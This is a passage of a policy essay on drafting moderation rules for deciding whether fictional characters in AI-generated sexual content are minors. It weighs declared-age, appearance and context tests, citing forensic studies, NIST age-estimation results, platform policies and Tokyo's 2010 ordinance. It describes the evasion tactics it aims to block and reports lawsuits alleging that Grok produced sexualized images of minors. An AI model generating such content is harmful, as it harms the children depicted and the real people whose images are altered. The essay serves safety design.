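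Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* that the line may lead the model to treat warnings about child abuse material as irrelevant to prompts that contain either word. He adds that putting these words next to "underage" might make the model more likely to emphasize them. Both effects are plausible, but he tests neither. A fair test would compare Grok's output with and without the line.

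Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI on behalf of three people, cites the instruction to argue that xAI deliberately designed Grok to produce sexual content. The plaintiffs say that someone used xAI's technology to alter real photographs of them as minors. For a real person, the actual age decides the matter, whatever "teenage" implies. Nothing in the firm's account suggests that the person responsible typed either word, so this case may reveal little about what the instruction did. Head Topics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* reports that Virginia also quotes the instruction in a consumer-protection suit, and that xAI has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

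The company denies that it tolerates such material. Elon Musk, who runs it, said in January 2026 that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, "Literally zero", and that the chatbot refuses illegal requests, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Teens allege Musk's Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors*. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that after Virginia and Oregon sued in November, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or generated, and said it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. In these replies, neither Musk nor the company defended the line about age words.

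The wording quoted here dates from late 2025, and xAI may have changed it since. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 June 2026, still describes training and instructing models to decline requests that show "clear intent" to engage in criminal activity. That passage concerns weapons and large-scale violence, so it is not evidence that xAI has kept the line about "teenage".

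JanitorAI, an adults-only platform where users create characters for roleplay with a chatbot, takes the opposite approach to the word "teenager". Under its *Minor Related Content* policy, updated in June 2026, framing a character as a "teenager" counts against a stated adult age. For sexual content, JanitorAI's default is better. A writer who means a 19-year-old can easily say so, and the other tests can then be used to check whether the rest of the content fits. Applying the same default to "girl" would block much ordinary writing about adult women, so that word should not count as a statement of age.

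The case for caution is stronger with images. A story may never specify a "teenage" character's exact age, but an image generator has to draw a particular face and body, and "teenage" is part of its instructions. How old the person in the picture looks therefore matters more than whether "teenage" can strictly include a 19-year-old.

### Characters who have lived for centuries

Fantasy fiction has many characters who look young but are very old. A program that only checks whether a character's stated age is at least 18 will pass a character who is described as 300 years old but has a child's body and manner.

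An age limit of 18 works for human beings because years lived go along with physical growth, experience and social standing. By convention, authors decide the facts of their fiction, so they can create characters for whom these don't go together. The stated age of such a character shows only how long the character has existed, and is not evidence of adulthood. For example, a member of a species that lives for a thousand years might well still be a child at 300.

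JanitorAI's policy covers centuries-old characters without mentioning them. It treats a character as a minor if, ignoring the stated age, the character gives the overall impression of being one. This test permits a 300-year-old who is an adult in appearance, conduct and social position, but not one who is a child in everything except stated age. Ignoring the stated age is a sound way to handle these characters, though the decision then depends on an overall impression.

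A test based on stated age can also block too much. A robot character may have an adult's body and mind but have been built only three years ago. If any stated age under 18 is decisive, the rule blocks sexual content about this robot, even though the writer hasn't said that it is a child. A drafter could let writers state an equivalent human age, but the writer would then supply both the age and the conversion. Accepting the wrongful block is simpler, and it affects few stories.

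### Characters who are minors in their source work

Fan fiction often uses characters who are under 18 in the original book, game or series. A user may declare that one of these characters is 21. This isn't suspicious in itself, since characters grow up and many sequels begin ten years later. But a writer can change the stated age and leave everything else about the character the same.

Here the reviewer has two declared ages from two authors. The original author set the first and had no interest in getting this request approved, so that age is more credible. The reviewer should accept the later age only if the new work gives some reason to believe the character has grown up.

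JanitorAI's policy allows an aged-up fictional character if the creator states an age of 18 or more and shows an adult stage of life throughout, but "a numerical age alone is insufficient". The character's circumstances must have changed, and the picture must show a convincingly mature version. Official artwork of the younger character is unacceptable regardless of the accompanying text. If the portrayal doesn't meet these requirements, JanitorAI treats the character as the original minor.

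JanitorAI forbids ageing up real minors altogether, as it clarified in its June update. The exception for growing up must cover only fictional characters, because a caption doesn't change a real person's age.

This part of the test relies on knowledge from outside the content. Someone has to recognize the character and know the original age, which is easy with a famous series and hard with an obscure one. The age may also differ between sources, as when a film adaptation makes a character older than in the book. A drafter can reduce this uncertainty by naming the version that counts, but a program given only a first name and the number 21 will usually fail to detect that the age was changed.

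### Where the statement has to appear

JanitorAI recognizes an adult age only in a character's personality or scenario fields. An age in the blurb, title, tags or opening message does not count, because the system does not reliably retain those parts.

A chatbot's language model writes each reply from the text that the service supplies at that moment. A service can include the permanent parts of a character's profile every time, but the opening message of a long conversation may drop out of that text, and the model may never receive a tag written for people browsing the site. The character can then be 25 on the page that visitors see but have no stated age in the text the model receives, leaving the model without any direction to keep portraying an adult.

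A rule about where the age must be stated helps reviewers find it and also makes the statement part of what produces the content, so an honest creator's declaration is more likely to have an effect. The rule does not make a dishonest declaration true, and JanitorAI says expressly that stating an age of 18 or more does not establish compliance.

The requirement that an age appear in a permanent field should apply only to adult ages. If a user says in the opening message that a character is 15, that is as informative as the same statement in the profile, even if the system later loses the message. A company that searched only the permanent fields would miss it.

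JanitorAI's general rule requires the age in the personality or scenario fields, but its passage on aged-up characters accepts it in the "personality or description". The two passages conflict if "description" means the blurb, and if it means something else, creators have to guess what. A rule that depends on where the age is stated should use one name for each field throughout.

### Draft wording

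A company that allows some sexual content about adults could write the test like this:

1. A declared age is a statement in words of how old a character is at the time of the scene. Numbers that describe anything else do not count.
2. A character is a minor if the user, the profile or the story gives that character an age under 18, wherever the statement appears. A later claim of an adult age for the same point in the story does not change this. A remark that the story clearly presents as a joke or a lie does not count.
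3. "Teenage", without a stated age of 18 or 19, counts as a statement that the character is under 18. "Girl" or "boy" alone states no age.
4. A stated adult age counts only if it is in text that the model receives every time it writes. It does not make content acceptable unless the depicted traits also fit an adult.
5. The number of years that a character has existed does not by itself show that the character is an adult.
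6. A fictional character who is a minor in the source work remains a minor unless the content shows the character at a later, adult stage of life. No statement can make a real minor an adult.
7. If the model introduced a minor age without prompting, the company blocks the content but does not penalize the user for that statement.

A program could apply most of the first three clauses, although it would have to be fairly capable to link a number to the right character, and recognizing a joke or a lie takes judgment. Clauses 4 and 6 depend partly on other tests. The draft doesn't fully decide the case of the character with a declared age of 25 in a secondary-school setting. Nothing makes the character a minor under clause 2, but the stated age isn't enough to allow the content under clause 4. If the user had mentioned an age of 16 for the character anywhere in the conversation, clause 2 would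 have decided the case.

Most of the remaining wrongful blocks are predictable. They include the three-year-old robot, the user who mistyped an age, and the writer who called a 19-year-old "teenage" without giving the number. That writer can fix the problem by stating the age, provided the rest of the content fits an adult.

Missed cases are the larger problem. Used alone, the draft identifies a minor only when someone has supplied an age or an age word, or when a reviewer recognizes the character from another work. If a writer gives no age or a false adult age, or someone shares a picture without a caption, reviewers have to decide from the depicted traits.

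## Writing a test based on bodily appearance

A test based on bodily features applies to the output itself, so a user can't pass it just by changing a caption or a stored profile. It can also catch a generator's mistakes. If a user asks for a woman of 30 and the model draws someone who looks 14, the test may flag the picture even though nothing in the prompt was wrong.

The EU's ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material gives image-generation companies a legal reason to check depicted appearance as well as declared age. Prose provides less evidence for an appearance test because a writer can choose a character's physical description as freely as the character's stated age.

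A test based on bodily appearance is least reliable near the age limit it is used to enforce. Most pictures are easy to judge, since any reviewer can see that a five-year-old is a child and that a grey-haired man is not. But people don't visibly change on their eighteenth birthday, and those in their late teens vary widely in how old they look.

### What doctors can tell from a picture

Courts faced this problem before generative AI existed. When police could not identify the person in sexual images, prosecutors still had to prove that the person was a minor, and they often asked doctors to judge the person's age from the images. The doctors commonly used the Tanner scale, which divides puberty into five stages by visible signs of physical development, with stage 5 being full maturity.

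The scale measures how far puberty has progressed. A doctor who knows a patient's age can use it to see whether the patient is developing early or late. An expert witness instead infers an unknown age from the stage, which is unreliable because people at the same stage are often not close in age. *United States v. Katz* (5th Cir. 1997), a US appeals court decision, records that the final stage on one of the scale's measures covers ages 12 to 19, so a physically mature person may be well under 18. It also records that the scale is not valid for all ethnic groups. Both sides in the case still accepted the scale as a scientifically valid way to determine age, and disputed only whether an expert could apply it to the images in evidence.

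Incomplete development is also poor proof that someone is a minor. Prosecution experts had commonly testified that Tanner stage 4 meant an age below 18. Rosenbloom and colleagues tested that claim in *Tanner stage 4 breast development in adults* (2012), using published images of 547 adult women. Four examiners independently classified each image as stage 4 or stage 5. At least one chose stage 4 for 26.5 per cent of the images, so a court that heard from a single expert could have received false evidence about more than a quarter of these women. All four chose stage 4 for only 17 images. The results show that adults can be at stage 4 and that specialists often disagree about whether they are.

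The images were Playboy centrefolds, according to Reuters Health. Magazine models are not a random sample of women, so the 26.5 per cent figure doesn't measure how common the sign is among adults. Posed photographs are also harder to classify than patients in a clinic. But reviewers of generated pictures also work from posed images, so the sample is quite a fair one for that purpose.

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Long* (1997), a paediatrician wrote that he could not determine that anyone in the seized material was under 18, because they were all physically mature. The government then sought a second opinion. A company can make a similar mistake, and bias its results, if it asks for another reviewer only when the first one finds that a character is an adult, or only when the first one finds a minor.

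The Tanner scale still has a limited use. Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues reviewed seven publications on the method and found it ineffective from stage 3 onwards. Stages 1 and 2 may support a finding that someone is under 18, but not an estimate of their exact age. The scale can therefore help with younger children, although most reviewers would recognize them as children without it.

### Judging age from the face

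Some research on faces is more encouraging. In *The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases*, Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues (2014) used frontal photographs of 50 girls and young women aged 10 to 19 from Germany, Italy and Lithuania. Experts' age estimates were off by an average of 1.63 years, and a computer program's by 1.47. The researchers concluded that visual analysis of the face is reasonably accurate up to age 18.

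Ferguson and Wilkinson (2017), in *Juvenile age estimation from facial images*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They showed 504 people 30 faces of white European children aged up to 16, cropped to remove clothing and other clues. Participants gave an exact age for 20 faces and chose an age band about five years wide for the other ten. They were right 33 per cent of the time overall, and some guesses were as much as 14 years too high. Participants who worked with children did no better than the others, nor did those who had children at home.

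These results are closer than they look, because the studies measured error differently. Ferguson and Wilkinson counted a guess at an exact age as wrong if it missed by a single year, while Ratnayake and colleagues averaged the size of the errors. When Ferguson and Wilkinson allowed a year either way, the share of correct answers to the exact-age questions rose from 16.5 to 42.8 per cent. That is still poor, but Ratnayake and colleagues' average error of a year and a half also implies many misses of two years or more.

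Neither experiment included anyone over 19, so neither measured how often viewers mistake a woman of 23 for a girl of 17, the error that produces wrongful blocks.

Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009), in *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, asked experts whether people who had completed puberty were above or below 18, and found major uncertainty. They concluded that no objective method existed and urged courts to be extremely cautious. Medical training may not help much. Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe an earlier experiment in which pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists were no better than lay people at telling whether physically mature women were adults.

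Kloess and colleagues also studied people doing work much like a content reviewer's. One researcher and four police employees independently coded images from a completed criminal case, and each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common. There was considerable agreement between coders, but also considerable disagreement. When the police employees later discussed the difficult images, most of the problems concerned the depicted person's stage of development or an ambiguous context.

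In *Can facial proportions taken from images be of use for ageing*, Cattaneo, Obertovà and colleagues used ratios between facial measurements to sort people into age groups. They placed 60.3 per cent correctly when they pooled three countries, and between 69.4 and 80.5 per cent when they analysed each country separately. Ferguson and Wilkinson point out that the groups were aged 6, 10, 14 and 18, and that the four-year gaps may have exaggerated the differences. A test for content rules has to separate neighbouring ages. The higher accuracy within each country also suggests that a formula fitted to one population may work less well on another, and a generated character may not belong to any population that researchers have measured.

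Even X-rays give only an approximate age. In *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination*, a program that estimated age from X-rays of the hand and wrist was off by an average of about eight months for people aged 15 to 19. The researchers recommend that such a program report a probability of adulthood instead of "adult" or "child". A drawn character has no skeleton to examine, and a picture of a face contains less information about age than an X-ray does.

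These studies show that no visible feature cleanly separates 17-year-olds from 20-year-olds. Reviewers will therefore disagree about many characters who look about that age, and more medical training or a longer list of features is unlikely to change this.

### Automated estimates

A company that generates millions of pictures can't have doctors or police officers look at each one, but it can use a program that estimates age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests such programs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial prototypes on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The photographs' records gave each person's age.

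The best average error of age-estimation programs on a common set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later. In results published in August 2025, one of the more accurate programs, from the developer Innovatrics, had an average error of 1.9 years on arrest photographs of people aged 18 to 24, 2.4 on border photographs and 3.0 on visa photographs. Other programs varied far more, including one that averaged 2.8 years of error on arrest photographs and 10.5 on visa photographs. A developer's best figure is therefore a poor guide to how the same program will perform on a different kind of photograph.

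Accuracy also depends strongly on sex and region of birth, and Hanaoka and colleagues found no program that was best for every group. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 a program by the developer ROC had the lowest average error for South Asian women, at 2.5 years. By May 2026 the gaps between groups were narrowing in the newest programs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

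The direction of the error matters as well as its size. If a program tends to underestimate the age of women from one region, a rule that relies on it will block adult characters who resemble them more often than other adult characters. If it tends to overestimate their age, the rule will miss more minors in that group. An overall average can hide both problems. Before buying such a program, a company should ask for its signed errors for each sex and region, which show whether it overestimates or underestimates age.

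### Raising the cut-off from 18 to 25

An average error of two or three years is large when the age limit is 18 and many characters look about 20. Companies can compensate by setting the cut-off above the legal limit. Suppose a program's estimates follow a normal curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average absolute error is then 3 × √(2/π), or about 2.4 years, the same as Innovatrics's average error on border photographs.

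The chance that a person of age *a* passes a cut-off *c* is 1 − Φ((*c* − *a*)/3), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. A cut-off of 18 is a third of a standard deviation above a 17-year-old's true age, so the 17-year-old has a 37 per cent chance of passing. A cut-off of 25 is 2.67 standard deviations above it, and the chance falls to 0.4 per cent.

| True age | Passes a cut-off of 18 | Passes a cut-off of 21 | Passes a cut-off of 25 |
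|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

The higher cut-off nearly eliminates missed cases, but it also blocks most people in their early twenties. If 100 photographs showed people of 17 and 900 showed people of 22, the program would miss 37 minors and wrongly block 82 adults with a cut-off of 18. With a cut-off of 25, it would miss fewer than one minor on average and wrongly block about 757 adults. That is about 18 additional wrongful blocks for each missed case prevented. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs showed minors, there would be about 200 additional wrongful blocks for each missed case prevented.

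Real programs probably make more large errors than this example implies. NIST reports how often programs estimate people aged 14 to 17 to be over 25. The lowest rate in May 2026 was 1.7 per cent, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update. In the example, even 17-year-olds, the oldest in that group, pass only 0.4 per cent of the time. The normal curve shows the trade-off, but a company should choose its cut-off from measured errors.

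NIST calls this kind of test "Challenge 25". A shop can ask a customer who looks under 25 for an identity document, and a 22-year-old who has one is served after a minute's delay. But a 22-year-old character has no document to show, so the block is final unless the company looks at other evidence. In practice the company has raised its age limit, and it should state in its policy that characters must look clearly older than 18, so that honest users know what to ask for.

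Blocking some pictures of adults may still be justified. A user whose picture is blocked can ask for an older-looking character, while a missed case means the company has produced a sexual image of an apparent minor. But a buffer works only if the service acts on blocks, because every new picture gives the program another chance to make a mistake. With a cut-off of 18, three pictures of 17-year-olds have a 75 per cent chance of including at least one that passes. With a cut-off of 25, the chance is about 1 per cent. Whatever the cut-off, a service should therefore send any request that repeatedly leads to blocked pictures for review.

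### Drawn and stylized characters

NIST can tell that an age estimate is three years too high because it knows the age of the person in the photograph. A generated character has no true age, so nobody can measure the error in an estimate of it. If a program estimates that a photorealistic character is 21, the result means at most that the picture resembles photographs of people who were about 21.

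Drawings make the problem worse. In many styles, artists give adults large eyes, small noses and simplified faces, which would suggest youth in a photograph. A program trained on photographs may treat these conventions as signs of youth. It could then estimate that every woman in a comic is 15, or produce estimates with no consistent relation to how old the characters look to readers.

A company could ask many viewers how old each drawn character looks and train a program to predict their answers. The program would be useful, but its accuracy would be measured by agreement with those viewers. People who know a style well may see an adult where newcomers see a child, so the company would have to decide whose impressions to use. Using the artist's stated age as the correct answer would be circular, because an appearance test is supposed to work when the stated age is in doubt. Audits that count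 apparent minors in a model's output have the same problem.

A human reviewer can compare the character with others in the same style, which a general-purpose age estimator can't easily do. If the artist draws children and adults differently, the reviewer can ask which group the character resembles. This works best for comics and games with a large cast. For a single generated picture, the reviewer has to rely on general familiarity with the style.

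ISEKAI ZERO, a platform where users create characters and storylines for AI roleplay, uses "visual appearance and mental capacity", not declared age, to determine whether a character is underage (*Content Creation Policy*, 2026). The policy specifically rejects the claim that a young-looking character is really 1,000 years old. Because the platform forbids realistic human images, its appearance test applies almost entirely to stylized characters.

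Read literally, the appearance test would allow sexual content about a character who is stated to be 15 but looks like an adult. Another line in the policy prevents this by treating any character under 18 as underage. Together, the two lines mean that a stated age under 18 makes a character a minor, but a stated age of 18 or over is not enough to make a character an adult. The policy should state this directly.

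The platform also bars characters in adult content from having "youthful characteristics", a much broader phrase than "child-like", which appears beside it. Most 20-year-olds have youthful characteristics, and so do most adults in some styles of drawing. Moderators who applied the phrase strictly would have to remove a great deal of content about adults. A sensible moderator would instead ask whether the character looks like a child, and "child-like" is the better phrase because it makes that test explicit.

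### Characters with mixed signs

A user can evade an appearance rule by mixing adult and childlike signs in the same figure. If the rule depends on particular features, the user needs to change only those. A program that examines only the face has a similar weakness, since it ignores the rest of the body.

A rule could treat a character as a minor if they have any childlike feature. This would be hard to game, but it would block huge numbers of adult characters, because most adults have some feature that is also common among teenagers. A rule that treated a character as an adult if they have any adult feature would be easy to game. Physical maturity would be an especially bad feature to rely on, because the last stage of puberty can begin at 12.

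A better rule is based on what the bodily features, considered together, suggest to a viewer. UK law takes the same approach in a clause on images with mixed physical characteristics. This overall-impression test, limited to the body, is harder to evade than a list of features but less predictable.

Accuracy figures for age estimators don't show how well the programs resist deliberate deception. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or cosmetics, so their error rates describe people who were not trying to disguise their age. A company that relies on an estimator should test it separately on pictures with conflicting signs of age, under the required legal and safety controls.

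A mixture of youthful and adult signs of age does not prove bad faith. Real adults often have a young face and an older-looking body, or the reverse, and Ferguson and Wilkinson note that some adults groom themselves to look younger.

### Adults who look young

Appearance rules exclude some characters who resemble real adults. Many people in their twenties look younger than they are, and other adults are unusually short or have a medical condition that affected their growth. A service that refuses to depict such adults in romantic or sexual stories treats them as though they were not fully adult, which they have reason to find insulting.

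The usual reply is that refusing to draw a character who looks 17 takes no rights away from a real 25-year-old who looks the same. Mistakes in a criminal trial are much more serious. Rosenbloom told Reuters Health that people were being convicted for "felonious bad taste", by which he meant downloading unpleasant but legal pictures of adults. Wrongly blocking a generated picture sends nobody to prison, so a company can reasonably tolerate more errors of this kind than a court can.

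This reply is convincing for a single refusal but less so for a consistent pattern. If a service almost never allows short characters to be sexual adults, short users still have grounds for complaint, even though no individual refusal was about them. The same is true if the age estimator guesses too low for one ethnic group. A company can't dismiss these complaints by pointing out that the characters are fictional, because the pattern affects how its service portrays real groups of people.

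Better drafting can remove part of the problem. Height and a slight build are poor evidence of age, since many adults are short or slight, so a rule should not treat a character as a minor because of them unless the face and proportions also suggest it. An adult of short stature usually has an adult face. This change will not help adults whose faces also look young, and a rule with a cut-off of 25 will exclude many of them. Anyone who chooses that cut-off should accept that it excludes adult characters, rather than pretend they were really children.

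ISEKAI ZERO shows how a company can make each mistake less harmful. When a non-sexual storyline includes a character who looks young, the platform switches on a setting that blocks sexual content but lets the story continue. A writer whose adult character triggers the setting by mistake loses the sexual scenes but keeps the rest of the work, which is a much smaller penalty than losing the character or being banned.

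The reply fails when the picture shows a real adult. An adult who uploads her own photograph has an actual age, and a company that refuses to edit it because she looks 17 is judging a person. If the company allows sexual edits of real people at all, it should require proof of age and consent, and the proof of age should override any estimate based on appearance.

### Draft wording

For a service that allows some sexual content about adults, the appearance test could read:

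1. A character in a picture is a minor if the character's face and bodily proportions, considered together, would lead an ordinary viewer to think that the character was under 18. A caption, prompt or profile does not change this.
2. Height, build or any other single feature does not by itself make a character a minor. No single feature makes a character an adult.
3. Reviewers compare a stylized character with adults and children in the same style. An automated age estimate does not decide the case unless the company has tested the program on that style.
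4. For a realistic picture, an automated estimate below 18 blocks the picture, and an estimate of 25 or more passes this test. An estimate between them leaves the character's age unclear.
5. In prose, the same test applies to the description of the character's body. If the text contains no such description, this test gives no answer.
6. If a picture shows a real person, that person's actual age decides.

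Clause 4 creates a lot of work. Given the errors in the earlier example, about 75 per cent of pictures of 22-year-olds and 37 per cent of pictures of 17-year-olds would fall into the unclear range. Narrowing the range would reduce that work but cause more missed cases or more wrongful blocks, depending on which end the company moved.

Under this draft, a picture of the character with a declared age of 25, a youthful appearance and a secondary-school setting could still be allowed or blocked. If ordinary viewers would take the character for 17, clause 1 blocks the picture whatever the declared age. If they would guess 20 or 22, appearance alone doesn't settle the question, and the reviewer has to consider what the character is doing in a school.

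## Writing a test based on setting, role and behaviour

To assess the character in a secondary school whose declared age is 25, we also need to know the character's role. That age is plausible for a teacher but not for someone who follows a pupil's timetable. Most readers can tell roughly how old a character is from the character's role, even if the author never states an age.

Contextual cues are most useful in prose. A writer can leave out a character's age and physical description, but a story can hardly do without places, relationships and conduct. A test based on these cues can therefore work for characters to whom the other two tests can't be applied. The cues also tend to run through the whole text, whereas an age may appear only once. If a character has homework due on Monday and needs a parent's permission to go out, readers will soon picture a child, even if the opening line gives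 the character's age as 25.

The difficulty is that adults also visit schools, live with their parents and play games.

### How much each cue is worth

A cue is strong evidence that a character is a minor if it is much more common among minors than among adults. Nearly all children play, but playfulness is a weak cue because most adults play too.

Cues can differ widely in how strongly they indicate that a character is a minor, as some invented figures show. Suppose one in ten of the young characters a service has to judge is a minor, so the odds are 1 to 9. A reviewer who finds a cue multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among minors than among adults. If attending a compulsory school as a pupil is 500 times more common among minors, the odds become 500 to 9, a 98 per cent chance that the character is a minor. If school-style clothing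 is six times more common, that cue alone gives a 40 per cent chance. A playful manner, with a ratio of 1.5, gives a 14 per cent chance, only slightly above the initial 10 per cent.

| Strength | Cues | Adults whom the cue can wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|
| Near-conclusive | Attending compulsory school as a pupil; having a legal guardian because of age | Very few, mainly pupils who started late or repeated years |
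| Suggestive | A school setting with no stated role; school-style clothing; a family role such as daughter or younger brother | Teachers, guests at a costume party, grown-up siblings |
| Weak | Naivety, playfulness, small size | A large part of the adult population, including some adults with intellectual disabilities |

Several suggestive cues together are stronger evidence than one, but by less than multiplying their ratios implies. Three cues with a ratio of six each would give odds of 216 to 9, or 96 per cent, if they were independent. But school clothing, a school bag and a classroom usually appear together. An adult character dressed as a pupil is likely to have the bag as well, so the bag adds little evidence beyond the clothing. A reviewer who treats every item as independent evidence will become far too confident.

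Even the strongest cues need careful interpretation. Guardianship is near-conclusive only when the character's age is the reason for it, because courts also appoint guardians for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. A school year implies different ages in different countries. Pupils in Year 12 in England are 16 or 17, while those in grade 12 in the United States are mostly 17 or 18. A fantasy academy may have no real equivalent. The timing of the scene also matters, because two people in their forties may talk about their old teachers at a school reunion.

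A large share of the avoidable mistakes involve university students. Nearly all of them are adults, though a few start at 17, but like school pupils they attend classes, fear exams and may live in dormitories. The word "student" can mean a pupil of 12 or a doctoral candidate of 40. A program that searches for such words will block a romance between two doctoral candidates that a reviewer who identifies the institution will allow.

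Family roles are weaker evidence of childhood than they sound, because a daughter may be 50 and a younger brother 35. Dependence does suggest childhood, for example when a parent decides the character's bedtime.

Some cues point to adulthood, such as a medical practice or a grown-up son. But a writer who wants approval can add a job title as easily as an age, so a job title alone deserves about as little weight as a stated age of 25. A job that shapes the plot is better evidence. If the character spends half the story treating patients, the writer has depicted a doctor and would have to rewrite the story to change that.

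### Tokyo's "non-existent youth"

In 2010 the governor of Tokyo asked the metropolitan assembly to adopt a rule for manga, animation and similar works that relied heavily on contextual cues. It introduced a new legal category, the "non-existent youth", which covered characters whom people would perceive as under 18 from their age, clothing, belongings, school year, background or anything else that brings a person's age to mind. The clause, translated here from Japanese, appears in 日本書籍出版協会・日本雑誌協会's *「東京都青少年の健全な育成に関する条例の一部を改正する条例案」への意見* (2010), a letter of opposition from Japan's associations of book and magazine publishers.

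The list omits face and build, although the closing phrase was broad enough to include them. The Japan Times' *Recklessly sexual characters* (2010) counted voice among the criteria, and Loo (2010), in *Tokyo Reps*, described the category as characters who appear or sound younger than 18. The clause itself refers to sound as a way of conveying the cues, so a spoken reference to a school year would have counted, but it's less clear that a high-pitched voice would have.

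The bill was milder than the criminal laws of New South Wales or the EU. The Tokyo metropolitan government stressed in a leaflet that people could still draw and publish such works and sell them to adults. Shops would have had to keep them in the adult section and refuse to sell them to anyone under 18. The clause would have covered a sexual scene with a young character only if the depiction was wanton and approving.

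Opposition was nevertheless broad. The publishers argued that the existing ordinance already covered unsuitable material, that officials could arbitrarily call even a wholesome work about adolescence unhealthy, and that authors would avoid the subject. According to Anime News Network's *Tokyo Nonexistent Youth Bill Faces Defeat in June* (2010), the opponents by June included the Japan Pen Club, the Japan Cartoonists Association and the Writers Guild of Japan. Governor Shintarō Ishihara conceded that "non-existent youth" and similar wording were vague and unsuitable.

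To reassure people, officials named scenes from six famous series, including *Doraemon* and *Dragon Ball*, that the bill would not restrict. Yukari Fujimoto, a manga scholar and former editor, replied that they had used criteria that were not in the bill. Her objection applies equally to a company that publishes a short rule and keeps the real tests in an internal manual. Examples help honest writers only if a different official applying the published rule would reach the same answers.

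The complaint of vagueness was only partly fair. By the standard in *Williams*, the clause was clear about the fact to be decided, and it listed the evidence officials should consider. But it didn't rank that evidence, so officials had no rule for cases where a declared age conflicted with a cue such as a school bag. The catch-all also let them add any cue they liked.

The full assembly rejected the bill on 16 June 2010 (Loo, 2010, *Tokyo's 'Nonexistent Youth' Bill Rejected by Assembly*). The government tried again in November. Anime News Network's *Tokyo to Resubmit Bill on Sexual Depictions of Youths* (2010) reported that 1,421 manga creators and others had objected to the earlier wording, and that the new version dropped the term "nonexistent youth" and avoided specific references to characters under 18. The assembly passed that version on 15 December, though critics still found its wording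 vague (Spurgeon, 2010, *Full Tokyo Assembly Passes Youth Bill*).

### What replaced it

The new test depends mainly on the act depicted. Under the ordinance (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, 1964, as amended), publishers and shops should try to keep from minors drawn or animated works that unjustly praise or exaggerate sexual acts that would break criminal law, or sexual acts between relatives too close to marry. In more serious cases, such as rape, the governor can designate a work, which bars shops from selling it to anyone under 18. The ordinance does not list age cues for characters.

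Some sexual offences exist only if the other person is under 13 or under 18, so an official who asks whether a depicted act would be a crime must first decide how old the character is. In 東京都's *青少年健全育成条例改正案における漫画等に関する質疑について* (2010), a record of its answers to the assembly, the metropolitan government said it would judge by age, clothing, belongings, school year, background and other matters from which age could be objectively inferred. This explanation brought back, almost word for word, the list from the rejected bill.

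Officials also said that some works draw a character whom young readers would plainly take for a child, then add a single line stating that the character is an adult. Such a work could still end up in the adult section. They took a similar view of stories that use an imaginary country with different laws as a pretext, but denied wanting to restrict invented settings as such. In both cases they gave more weight to the whole depiction than to the author's convenient statement. This approach is sensible, but it requires somebody to read the work.

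Tokyo considers works one at a time. Officials consult the industry's self-regulatory bodies, and an advisory council then discusses each book before the governor designates it. Other parts of Japan also use blanket designation, under which shops restrict any work with more than a set amount of sexual content. The metropolitan government acknowledged that blanket designation is faster and reaches more works, but said that shops apply it unevenly. An AI company that handles millions of requests can't have a council discuss each one, so it will need something closer to blanket designation for most requests and can reserve careful reading for the rest.

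### Age rules in Japan's adult-game industry

Industry reviewers face a similar problem of volume. *美少女ゲーム（成人向けＰＣゲームソフト）業界の概要* (2006), an overview by コンピュータソフトウェア倫理機構, an ethics body for Japanese adult PC games, reports 1,930 titles in fiscal 2005, or about 37 a week. Roughly half were in an animated style. With that much material, reviewers have a strong reason to look for signs they can find quickly, such as a word that names a particular kind of school.

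The terms used for a setting are among the easiest details to change. Game makers reportedly responded to age rules by replacing specific school terms with vaguer ones. This account is unconfirmed, so it is better treated as an illustration than as proof of how the industry behaved. If the makers kept the classrooms and uniforms, players would have seen the characters much as before, but a reviewer checking for the original terms would have found nothing.

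Industry rules also have limited reach. The same overview estimated that about 11,000 amateur circles, including groups that made books, operated outside the commercial companies it counted. Tokyo had the same problem with manga, since about 51 per cent of the works it had designated since fiscal 2004 came from publishers outside the self-regulatory bodies. A company that runs its own AI service controls all of that service, but users it refuses can go to another one.

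### Rules about themes

If a rule prohibits a theme, reviewers can apply it without deciding a character's age. Google's *Sexually explicit content*, part of the policies for websites and apps that carry Google's advertising, gives "teen-themed pornography" as an example of non-consensual sexual themes, "whether simulated or real". A reviewer applying this rule looks at how the content presents itself, and a statement that the character is 19, or proof that the actor is 30, does not change the theme.

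Theme rules are hard to evade by declaring an age, and they suit a drafter who wants to suppress a market, but "theme" has no obvious boundary. Google's heading of non-consensual themes is an odd fit for a story about two nineteen-year-olds in love. Reviewers will disagree about whether one remark about a first term at university makes a story teen-themed.

Japanese publishers had raised this problem before the Tokyo bill existed. *第28期東京都青少年問題協議会答申素案「メディア社会が拡がる中での青少年の健全育成について」への意見* (日本書籍出版協会・日本雑誌協会, 2009) objects that a draft report to the metropolitan government used genre labels that the trade did not recognize and the government had not defined, so nobody could tell which magazines they covered. A company that prohibits a theme should therefore describe what the theme consists of, such as presenting a character's youth or schooling as the source of sexual interest.

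A loose label does little harm in Google's policy because the same policy prohibits graphic sexual content in general. If a reviewer mislabels an explicit story as teen-themed, Google would not have allowed ads on it anyway. On a service that allows erotica about adults, the same mistake would block a story that the rules permit.

### Rules about mentality

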